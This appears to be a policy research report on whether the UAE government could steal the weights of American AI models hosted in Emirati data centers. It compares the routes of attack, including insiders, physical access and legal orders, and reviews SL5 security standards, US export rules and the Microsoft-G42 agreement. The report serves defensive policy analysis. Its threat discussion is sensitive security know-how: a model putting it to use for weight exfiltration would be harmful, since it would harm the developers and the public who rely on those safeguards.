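The UAE government could also demand access openly. It could order G42 to admit inspectors or an American company's local staff to hand over keys, and it could arrest anyone who refused. RAND counts legal cover among the resources of attackers at OC4 and OC5. Emirati agents acting on orders would keep that cover in an Emirati data center, unlike foreign spies caught breaking in.

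Ordering a company or its staff to hand over weights takes authority rather than skill, so the hacking record is of limited use in judging this route. None of the known cases involved an order to a cloud company to give up a customer's data. But the UAE has used its courts harshly against individuals, including Mansoor, whom it tried in secret, so an employee in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to take an order to cooperate seriously.

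An order to the American company would alert it, and it could then shut down the machines or withhold keys that it kept in the United States. If the local staff had no way to get the keys, threatening them would not produce a usable copy of the weights. An order to G42, the landlord, would be more dangerous because G42 could carry it out without telling the American company.

### How the routes compare

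| Route | The UAE's record of the skill | What being the host adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion over the network | Documented against ordinary company systems | A little, through the lines into the building |
| Employees' phones and accounts | Documented many times | Very little, since operators can hack phones abroad |
| Recruited or pressured staff | Suggested by Project Raven | A great deal, through jobs, residence and the police |
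| Physical access to machines | No public evidence | A great deal, since a state-linked company owns the building |
| Tampering before installation | No public evidence for hardware | A great deal for building equipment, less for chips |
| Legal orders | Not a matter of skill; no known order of this kind | The power itself |

Hosting a data center helps the UAE least with hacking, where it has already proved its skill, and most with gaining physical access and recruiting insiders, where the public knows almost nothing about its abilities. An AI company that judged the danger only by the hacking record would protect its engineers' phones but might neglect the people and equipment in the building. These routes can also be combined. For example, spyware might reveal that a technician was in debt, and the technician might then agree to plug in a device. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind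 of defense does not make up for a gap in another.

### Where the UAE falls on the capacity scale

The UAE could afford an operation to steal the weights. An OC4 operation costs up to $10 million, less than a typical Pegasus contract. Even the $1 billion budget of an OC5 operation is only about 3% of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE.

Outside assessments of the UAE's cyber skill differ. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organization, compared the cyber power of ten countries. According to a summary in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the institute noted that the UAE used cyber tools for intelligence, especially surveillance, but found no world-class strength in other categories. It added that the country could afford to buy services from abroad. *Firewalls and Fault Lines*, an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes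 the Emirati and Saudi cyber programs as mature and says they have used offensive tools to disable infrastructure and collect intelligence at scale. Both assessments could be right, because a program can be mature without being among the best in the world.

OC4 on RAND's scale is the best single estimate for the UAE. RAND puts many of the world's intelligence agencies at that level, so the UAE doesn't have to match the United States or China to qualify. Its thousands of phone-hacking operations and repeated use of previously unknown software flaws are good evidence that it belongs there. For attacks on hardware, OC4 is a cautious assumption. The scale fits the UAE imperfectly because RAND assumes that an attacker at one level can do everything that attackers at lower levels can.

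Little in the public record suggests that the UAE operates at OC5. DarkMatter bought the exploits for Karma, and some of Stealth Falcon's tools build on a free framework that security testers use. These operations were competent, but they don't show expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The UAE could be more capable than they suggest, since the public tends to hear about the operations that went wrong. It could also improve quickly by hiring, as DarkMatter did. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-resourced attackers in particular.

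Hosting makes the UAE more dangerous than an ordinary OC4 attacker. Top states spend money and years of preparation partly to gain access: a person in the building, a device in the right room and protection from the police. The UAE could have these from the day construction begins. It would still need people who could get the weights out of a protected chip, and it would be an obvious suspect if anyone discovered the theft. It is best described as an OC4 attacker with some of the advantages of OC5. A data center in Abu Dhabi that met every requirement of SL4 would therefore be less secure against the UAE than against an ordinary OC4 attacker, and a company that wanted reliable protection would need security closer to SL5.

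### What SL5 requires

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first draft, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

The standard's network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and can run only tested and signed software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defense still can't send out the whole model in a reasonable time. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take almost four months to leak.

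The same limit applies to the model's answers. A link of that speed could carry about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 400 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the data center. Such a link might be enough for a research team but not for a chatbot serving a whole country.

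A speed limit on the network does nothing to stop someone who walks out with a storage drive, so the standard also has strict physical rules:

- Protected rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, normally no windows, and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off.
- People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Everyone else needs an escort.
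- Phones and other wireless devices stay outside, as do cameras and microphones.
- The AI chips control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering, perhaps by erasing their data when they detect it.

Chip companies would have to build in these last features years in advance. Nevo adds that the US government has withheld some of its own anti-tamper technology because the technology is sensitive.

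The plan fits the UAE badly, in part because the standard is designed mainly for a company that uses its best models for its own research. That is why the network it describes can do without public connections. But American companies want data centers in the Gulf largely to serve customers, and RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 for models in public use would take more research.

The other difficulty is finding a government that can help. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against the most capable states, and think companies may need government involvement. RAND likewise expected SL5 to require help from the national security community. In the United States, a company could ask its own government to help vet staff and watch for spies. In the UAE, the company would be trying to keep out the very government best placed to investigate local workers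 and guard the perimeter. The US government could help from a distance, but it has no police powers in the UAE.

Ordinary data centers fall far short of this standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, concludes that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* only in July 2026. Data centers outside the Gulf have these problems too, but one in the US would not have a foreign government as its landlord.

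### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more limited facility that would meet SL5 while running a finished model. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would keep every component as simple as possible and use mathematical proofs to check that the most important ones behave as specified. RAND says builders could do this today with proven technology.

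The new design is meant to reach SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024, by giving up some use of the models. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, wrote in his later essay that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the new design unsuitable for many purposes, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is still a proposal, and RAND suggests producing detailed designs and prototypes next.

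All three restrictions would be awkward in the UAE. A popular AI service needs fast connections to large numbers of people, its developer regularly updates the software, and technicians have to replace broken parts. A small service for a few sensitive users might work within the limits, but nationwide ChatGPT could not. Even the small service would need control over who entered the building, which G42 owns under the present arrangement.

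## What rules and safeguards now protect weights hosted in the UAE?

US export law controls who may receive advanced AI chips in the UAE, but it no longer has a rule specifically for model weights. Until July 2026, the US government could attach security conditions to each chip shipment it licensed. It has since allowed the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies to receive chips there without a license. Protection of the weights now depends mostly on the American companies' own security, their contracts with G42 and the UAE's wish to keep buying American technology.

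### The July 2026 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Department of Commerce, sorts countries into groups that affect how easily they can receive sensitive goods. The UAE used to be in Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which reflect concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology. On July 10, 2026, BIS removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, alongside longstanding US allies in Europe and Asia. The rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

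Membership of A:5 normally benefits a whole country. In the UAE, BIS restricted the main benefits to a list of approved entities, and anyone else there still needs a license for advanced AI chips. The list includes all UAE government agencies, among them the defense ministry and armed forces. It also includes G42 and its cloud computing subsidiary Core42, for a limited time. The American companies on the list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries.

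The government agencies and the American companies can also use an exemption called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods, including some military equipment. G42 and Core42 can get the chips but can't use this exemption, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The exemption could slightly help American companies protect weights, because BIS expects them to use it to bring in security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras for their data centers.

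The approval of government agencies matters most for the risk of theft, because the Emirati state can now directly buy the chips it would need to run a stolen model. The approval excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors but not intelligence agencies, so the agencies that directed Project Raven appear to qualify. BIS's general rules on forbidden uses and users still apply, so an exporter needs a license if it knows that goods are going to, for example, a nuclear weapons program.

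Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the applicant's compliance record. The rule sets no minimum standard for guarding a data center or the models inside it.

### The condition that G42 become American

G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that if the two companies do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Even if they do become U.S. companies, the regulation itself seems to let their approval lapse unless BIS gives notice.

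Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. Registering G42 in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require an American headquarters or American owners. Emirati officials have reportedly promised a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

The choice would greatly affect the safety of weights. A new legal address would bring the parent company more firmly under US law but could leave Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, in control. If independent American investors bought most of G42 and actually ran it, he would no longer be the landlord, and the new owners might fire managers who agreed to a quiet request from Emirati intelligence. But the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati police could arrest the people who work in them.

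The deadline also gives BIS some leverage. If the two companies have to apply again, BIS could ask for security measures it left out of the July rule.

### What earlier licenses required

Before July, advanced chips bound for the UAE needed a license, which the US government could refuse, restrict or later revoke. In September 2024, according to Chavez, it approved chips for a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE but limited who could use them and how, partly to keep them from China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Just Security quotes the conditions as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 had received only a first batch, of undisclosed size, when the July rule made further licenses unnecessary.

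Only the outline of these conditions is public. Chavez expected licenses under the 2025 US-UAE agreement to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to allow US inspections. Morgan Lewis writes that some Emirati companies built special compliance systems to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion (passing goods to someone not allowed to have them).

Conditions like these would have given weights some protection even if officials had written them with Chinese smuggling in mind. Security that keeps out Chinese agents can also keep out Emirati ones, as long as the Emirati state doesn't control access. Inspections would also have made it riskier to run a stolen model in secret. But chips that arrive without a license don't carry any of these conditions.

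The loss may be smaller in practice than in law. Companies that have already paid for compliance systems may keep them, and Morgan Lewis expects those systems to shape what US officials look for from other companies in the region. Even in 2025, Chavez doubted that licenses gave the United States much ongoing knowledge of how a foreign data center worked. BIS can presumably still take a company off the approved list, but it gave up one of its main ways of learning that something was wrong.

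### Does any US rule cover the weights themselves?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), but the United States never enforced it. The rule restricted chip exports worldwide and created a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, those whose developers keep the weights private. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

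A company would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, unless an exemption applied. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, and to refuse most others, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The UAE was not one of the 18.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin, reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half. BIS deleted it on November 19, 2026, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*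 (2026). Kessler had told Congress that July that the administration no longer intended to write a replacement.

An American company therefore no longer faces a license requirement written for model weights when it puts its best model in an Emirati data center. BIS's general rules still restrict who may receive a technology and for what purpose, but they do not tell a company how well to guard it. The list of approved entities covers chips, not weights. Anthropic is not on the list, but Microsoft is, and it can run Anthropic's models on chips that it receives in the UAE without a license.

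A control on weights would have let BIS decide beforehand whether a model could go to the UAE and, if so, require particular defenses. American companies now make both decisions themselves. The control would not have stopped the Emirati government or anyone else from stealing weights, since a thief would be unlikely to ask BIS for permission.

Developers could also keep the weights in the United States and serve Emirati customers over the internet, which BIS has traditionally treated much more leniently than sending technology abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this approach to a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. It also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it. While the regulations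 controlled weights, developers had a legal reason, at least on paper, to serve the UAE from the United States. Now that the control is gone, the main remaining reasons to do so are security and the developers' own caution.

The November rule tightened BIS's approach to remote access, but only to limit China's use of American chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Data centers that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The July approvals do not override this end-use rule, so it appears to cover G42 as well. The rule restores some of the control over Chinese customers that critics of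 the July rule thought the United States had lost, but it does not stop the UAE from copying a model.

### The dispute over US oversight

BIS presented the July rule largely as a reward for a military partner. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's support for US operations, including the 2026 campaign against Iran, and its "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic spending on AI infrastructure with investment in the United States. In the Federal Register, BIS said it has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

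Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argued that the US decision to raise the UAE's export status would improve AI security, and he called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

By contrast, the critics in Just Security thought weights might become harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government had less "visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" in the Gulf. They wrote that G42 could now buy millions of chips and host leading models without the conditions placed on earlier shipments, and they saw no new security commitments from the UAE in return.

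Critics of the rule also questioned the administration's motives. Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). These ties make it more likely that a future Congress or administration will revisit the rule, though they don't show that it is bad for security. An American company planning to keep weights in the UAE for years can't assume that the current terms will last.

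BIS and its critics are partly concerned with different dangers. BIS was mainly worried about diversion, which the UAE has taken visible steps to prevent. Chavez records that G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. But the UAE could keep every American chip out of Chinese hands and still copy an American model for its own use. BIS's published reasons don't address that possibility, and an officer who tracks shipments is unlikely to notice such copying.

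The critics are right that the United States gave up the power to set conditions on these shipments. Their claim about weights is less certain, as they acknowledge. American companies will presumably operate most of the systems that hold their weights, and their engineers can see far more of what happens there than a visiting inspector could. Government oversight matters more on computers that G42 runs itself, where a stolen copy would be easiest to use.

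A company may also have reasons not to report an intrusion. Chavez warned that American firms might act differently on governance and human rights to preserve their access to Gulf money and markets. A company that found signs of an Emirati intrusion would have to weigh telling Washington against the risk of losing billions of dollars in business with its landlord. A license that required it to report intrusions would have removed that choice.

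### The Microsoft-G42 agreement

Microsoft's 2024 security agreement with G42 has a misleading official name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The agreement is between the two companies, although the US and Emirati governments contributed to the negotiations.

The companies had not released the agreement's text when Chavez wrote, so he relied on public reporting for its terms. G42 agreed to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is supposed to review the companies' compliance every quarter. A company that breaks the agreement can face financial penalties, and disputes go to arbitration in London. Microsoft has said that it considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate advanced chips and model weights, physically and in software, from the rest of the data center. That would be the most useful measure for protecting weights, but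 having considered it does not commit Microsoft to building it.

Because disputes go to arbitration in London, Microsoft would not have to accuse G42, the national security adviser's company, in an Emirati court. But Microsoft could bring a case only after it suspected a theft, and compensation from G42 would not recover the stolen copy of the weights. Microsoft would also have to show that G42 had broken its promises. If Emirati agents entered the building without G42's help, or if an Emirati law forced G42 to let them in, the outcome might depend on contract clauses that nobody outside the companies has seen.

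Stargate UAE still had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025. It came under a partnership that the two governments had announced that May. The UAE had promised in broad terms to adopt security measures compatible with American ones, but the two sides had not settled the details or how to enforce them. OpenAI and G42 may have agreed on more since then, publicly or privately. In the July rule, BIS approved both companies for chips without requiring a security agreement between them.

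### Whom the safeguards bind

The table sets out who has to follow each safeguard and what can happen if they don't.

| Safeguard | Who has to comply | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on chip licenses before July 2026 | Exporters and the companies receiving chips | Loss of the license |
| List of approved entities | Exporters, and anyone who wants to stay on the list | Removal from the list |
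| Microsoft-G42 agreement | Microsoft and G42 | Financial penalties and arbitration in London |
| US-UAE partnership on AI | Both governments, in broad terms | Not settled as of October 2025 |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Exporters and data center operators | Export restrictions, and possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion |

Of these, only the partnership between the governments calls for the UAE itself to protect American technology in general, and its terms are the vaguest. The agreement with Microsoft is more precise but does not bind Emirati intelligence agencies, which never signed it. Sheikh Tahnoun's roles at G42 and as an adviser to the state make this weakness worse. If Emirati intelligence stole a model with G42's help, G42 might have to pay a penalty, but the state would still have the model.

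A contract also can't cancel a government order. If an Emirati ministry told G42 to open a server room, arbitrators in London could later order G42 to pay damages for obeying, but they could not stop the ministry from getting in. Chavez warned more generally that a host nation's sovereignty over the buildings and equipment might override American influence unless the two sides had set clear legal terms.

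The UAE government has a strong reason to behave well, because the United States can withdraw the export privileges it granted in July. BIS could return the country to a less favorable group or shorten the list of approved entities, and Emirati data centers would then struggle to get the newest chips. In November, BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion of the remote-access rule could face import restrictions or a lower export status. That warning concerned Chinese companies' use of chips, but BIS could presumably respond similarly to the theft of a model.

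The threat to revoke export licenses is weaker than it looks. Chavez noted that revoking them is politically difficult and expensive, and happens only after the damage is done. Washington would be punishing a country it had just rewarded for help in a war, and hurting American companies that had spent heavily there. It would also need convincing evidence that the UAE was responsible, which took researchers years to assemble in some of the phone-hacking cases. Technical defenses, such as keeping the decryption keys in the United States, do not depend on the UAE's promises or on Washington's willingness to punish it.

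## Does the hacking record show that the UAE would take model weights?

The UAE's hacking makes it more likely that the country would steal an AI model, but it is far from proof. The decision to copy a partner's model would depend on how much the UAE wants one and what it would lose if caught, and the known cases are weak evidence about either.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

To steal model weights, a government needs the skill and money (capability), a decision to do it (intent) and a way to get near them (opportunity). Project Raven and the later spyware cases are good evidence of capability against phones and ordinary company networks, but not against guarded AI chips. Opportunity comes from Emirati control of the buildings and the police, which the UAE would have even if it had never hacked anyone, so the hacking record has little bearing on it.

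Intent is the hardest part to judge. The hacking cases are evidence that the UAE is willing to break into other people's systems, but not that it wants an American company's model. Intent can also change faster than a company can move a data center. A government with no wish to steal a model this year might want one after a quarrel with Washington. Brookings lists the theft of weights among the risks of building AI data centers abroad, but leaves it to later papers to assess how likely each risk is.

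### What a stolen model would be worth

Gekker and colleagues warn that an adversary who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. The UAE would probably gain less than that, because it can already lawfully rent the leading models and download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models about one year behind the best closed ones. A stolen model would therefore give the UAE roughly a year's lead over what it could have for free, and that lead would shrink with each new open-weight release unless the UAE kept stealing newer models.

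The UAE could also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, partly by going through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was asking. Distillation breaks the American developers' terms of use and usually produces an imperfect imitation, but it would be much easier for the UAE than taking the weights from a guarded building.

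An intelligence agency would still prefer an actual copy of the weights for finding software flaws or sifting through intercepted messages, since no American company would see the requests. The UAE is also short of people who could build an equivalent model. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

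Some evidence suggests that Emirati leaders prefer lawful ways to depend less on American companies. The Abu Dhabi AI investor MGX has put more money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral. Just Security notes that most new Gulf deals are about applying existing AI, not building the most advanced models. Weights are valuable enough to tempt any government, but the UAE has less need to steal them than a country that the United States has cut off from its technology.

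### Spying on friends

The suspected spying on Downing Street and Project Raven's break-ins at American companies suggest that a partnership with the United States would not be enough to protect an American model.

Friendly states spy on one another all the time, but that is limited reassurance because some of them also steal technology. *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), a report by the US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said that countries with close ties to the United States had used hacking and other spying to get American technology and trade secrets. It added that allies and partners "often take advantage of the access they enjoy". An earlier US counterintelligence report had made the same complaint. In the Washington Times (2011), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, named France and Israel as allies that had done this.

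The Downing Street case does little to set the UAE apart from other possible hosts if spying on allies is common. But if allies also steal technology, an AI company should be somewhat suspicious of any capable host, even one with no known hacking record. The host would own the building that holds the AI chips, and few partners have had access that good.

Unlike most hosts, the UAE has one official, Sheikh Tahnoun, in charge of both security and AI. This removes a barrier to theft but also gives him a reason for restraint. Outsiders can't tell which matters more, and a successor might judge the risks differently.

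### Whom the operators chose

The known victims of Emirati hacking were mostly activists, journalists, lawyers and officials. No Emirati operator is publicly known to have stolen a company's industrial secrets. This counts in the UAE's favor, since a state that habitually stole technology would probably have left some trace of it in more than a decade of documented hacking.

Published cases would lean toward dissidents even if the same operators also went after companies. Citizen Lab looks for attacks on activists and journalists, so those are the attacks it finds. A company that discovers an intruder is more likely to hire a private security firm and keep quiet. The shortage of published attacks on companies is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. Raven's managers did admit that their targets included companies, but didn't say what the team wanted from them.

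The attempted attack on a Turkish defense company in March 2025 is the closest thing to an exception. Check Point Research attributed it to Stealth Falcon, a group it has also seen pursuing government and defense targets in Qatar, Egypt and Yemen. *CISA, Microsoft warn of Windows zero-day used in attack* (The Record, 2025) reports Check Point as saying that some in the industry had connected the group with the UAE in the past, but that Check Point did not make such connections itself. A defense company also holds information about its own country's armed forces, so the attackers may have wanted military intelligence rather than the company's designs. The case is a reason to doubt that the UAE hacks only people and governments, but it is weak evidence that the UAE steals technology.

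### What the UAE would have to lose

The best argument that the UAE would not steal model weights is that it could lose far more than a model is worth, starting with the favored export status it gained in July 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the new status as recognition that the UAE is one of America's most trusted technology partners. The country also relies on American military support against Iran, whose missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. A government that weighed these risks calmly would not steal a model to gain a year's lead in AI.

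But the threat deters the UAE only if it expects to be caught. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a stolen model running on a closed government network looks much like any other computing job. The UAE could reduce the risk of detection further by using the copy only for secret work.

The Pegasus affair is a small test of whether the fear of losing a supplier restrains Emirati leaders. If the English family court was right, agents of the ruler of Dubai risked losing a valuable intelligence tool over a private quarrel, since NSO could cut off any customer that misused its spyware. The case is only limited evidence about model weights, because losing American chips and protection would be far worse than losing one company's spyware.

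The fear of losing American support also restrains the UAE only while it expects to keep that support. If relations broke down, Washington would have little left to threaten, and a copy of a leading model would be worth more to the UAE because it could no longer rent one. The weights might still be in Abu Dhabi at that point, so American companies would need to be able to destroy them or make them unreadable before the UAE could take them.

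The UAE can also benefit from hosting American models without stealing anything. Brookings points out that once companies depend on expensive buildings abroad, the host state gains leverage over American decisions. If a theft were discovered, those companies would leave and the UAE would lose that leverage.

### The age of the record

Much of the best evidence is old. The Raven managers' statement covers nothing after November 2019, and most of the Pegasus attacks linked to the UAE took place in 2020 or earlier. The UAE has since become a much closer partner of the United States and has far more to lose, so the old cases are a better guide to what it can do than to what it would choose to do now. Hacking skills can fade too, but the UAE could buy them in 2016 and presumably still can.

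The drop in known operations since 2021 is weak evidence that the hacking stopped. Reuters exposed Project Raven about three years after the team moved to DarkMatter, and Citizen Lab disclosed the suspected Downing Street infection almost two years after it happened. Operations from 2025 or 2026 may not have come to light yet. If Stealth Falcon works for the UAE, the attempt in Turkey shows that the hacking continued until at least last year.

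### Has anyone stolen model weights before?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights anywhere. They distinguish theft from leaks, so their statement does not cover the leaks at Meta and Mistral.

The best-known security incidents since then did not involve stolen weights either. In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited test and had used the model regularly since. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying it, because the developer can close the account. In October, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI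 engineer with bugging an executive conference room to learn about the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly copied models' behavior, not their weights.

This lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights. A company may not notice that a file has been copied, or may notice and not tell the public. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology and stole details about how it was designed. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, because it reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government. The public found out from the press the following year.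 Governments also have a reason to keep thefts secret, since announcing one can reveal how they detected it.

If most thefts of weights stay secret, the lack of a reported theft should only slightly lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that one has already happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four out of five thefts stay secret and that the analyst's initial estimate is 10%. If no theft has been reported, the analyst should lower that estimate only to about 8%.

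The lack of reported thefts by the UAE is even weaker evidence that it would not take model weights. The first buildings on the AI campus are not yet in service, so nobody has had much opportunity to steal from them. American models were probably already running in other Emirati data centers, but the largest and most valuable targets are only now arriving.

### How far should the record move an estimate?

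Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, can show roughly how much a hacking record matters. The numbers below are invented. Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about the UAE's hacking thinks there is a 5% chance that a host like the UAE would steal weights if it could. Suppose 60% of hosts that would steal weights have a hacking record like the UAE's, compared with 20% of those that would not. A host that would steal weights is then three times as likely to have such a record as one that would not.

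Of 1,000 such hosts, 50 would steal weights, and 30 of those would have the record. Of the 950 that would not steal, 190 would have the record too. So 220 hosts would have the record, and 30 of them, or about 14%, would steal. It is quicker to do the same calculation with odds, multiplying the 1 to 19 odds before the evidence by three to get 3 to 19.

In this example, the record nearly triples the analyst's estimate, but theft remains unlikely. The result depends heavily on the initial estimate. An analyst who started at 20%, perhaps because so many allies steal technology, would end up at about 43%.

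The result depends just as much on the factor of three. Plenty of governments hack dissidents' phones, and many of them would probably never steal an AI model, so such hacking justifies a factor not far above one. With a factor of 1.5, the analyst's estimate would rise from 5% to only about 7%. A proven theft of a partner's technology would justify a much larger factor, but nobody has documented one by the UAE.

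Reuters' reporting, the managers' sworn statement, the State Department's charging letter and Loujain Alhathloul's lawsuit all describe one program, Project Raven. Once an analyst is sure that the program existed, another account of it is about as likely whether or not the UAE would steal weights, so it should barely change the estimate. An analyst who treated three of these accounts as separate evidence and multiplied the odds by three for each would seriously overstate the risk, getting odds of 27 to 19, or a 59% chance of theft.

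More reports help establish that the program was real. Suppose the factor of three applies to the program itself, and a report of it has a 90% chance of appearing if the program existed and a 10% chance if it did not. One report would raise the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 10.5%, and a second, independently researched report would raise it to about 13%. Further reports about the same program could not raise it above 14%.

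Different hacking cases can overlap in a similar way. The attribution of the Al Jazeera hack, for example, relies partly on the attribution of the Ahmed Mansoor hack. Even cases with separate evidence may show the same thing, that the UAE hacks its critics. After nine proven attacks on activists, an AI company would learn very little from a tenth.

### Keeping a copy or passing it on

The United States might never know if the UAE stole a model and kept it for its own agencies. If the weights reached China, the United States would lose some of its lead over its main rival.

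The hacking record is better evidence of whether the UAE would steal a model for itself than of whether it would pass one to China. G42's past dealings with Chinese companies are more relevant to the second risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), written after a trip sponsored by the UAE embassy, mentions US intelligence from 2022 that G42 had allegedly provided technology to Huawei that later helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 has since cut many of its Chinese ties to get American chips. Giving China a stolen model would break the promise Washington cares about most, so the UAE would have even more reason to avoid doing that than to avoid stealing a model for itself.

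Theft by the UAE would also make a leak to China more likely, even if no Emirati official wanted one. Chinese spies would have a second copy of the weights to target, and the developer could do nothing to protect it.

The UAE could also help China without stealing weights. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer that Gulf states could let Chinese companies use their chips over the cloud, or train models themselves and send them to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts the first option.

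A leak to China might be easier to discover than a copy that stayed in Abu Dhabi, because a Chinese company could release a product that behaved much like an American model. But distillation can also produce that resemblance, so investigators would have to show that the company had the weights themselves and that they came from the UAE.

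## Which models could reasonably be kept in the UAE, and on what conditions?

A developer can decide separately for each model whether to host it in the UAE. Openly released weights can run there with few precautions, and older closed models with stricter ones. For now, developers should serve their most capable models to Emirati users from data centers in other countries, and should train new models outside the UAE. Brookings also asks which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It expects the risk to vary with the type of work, whether an American or a foreign company runs the facility, and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. A developer can choose the work and who runs the facility, but it has little influence over the UAE's aims.

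### Openly released weights

Nobody needs to steal weights that the developer has already published, so G42 could run such models on its own machines without an American company in charge. Customers would still have to trust G42 not to read their questions or alter the model, for example to make it write code with hidden flaws. A customer can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, but this shows only that the stored copy is genuine. To check that the chips are running that copy, the customer would need confidential computing. A company that retrains an open model on private data should treat the result as a closed model, because the new weights are worth stealing.

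Open models appeal to the UAE mainly because no foreign company or government can take them away. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as calling frontier open models "essential".

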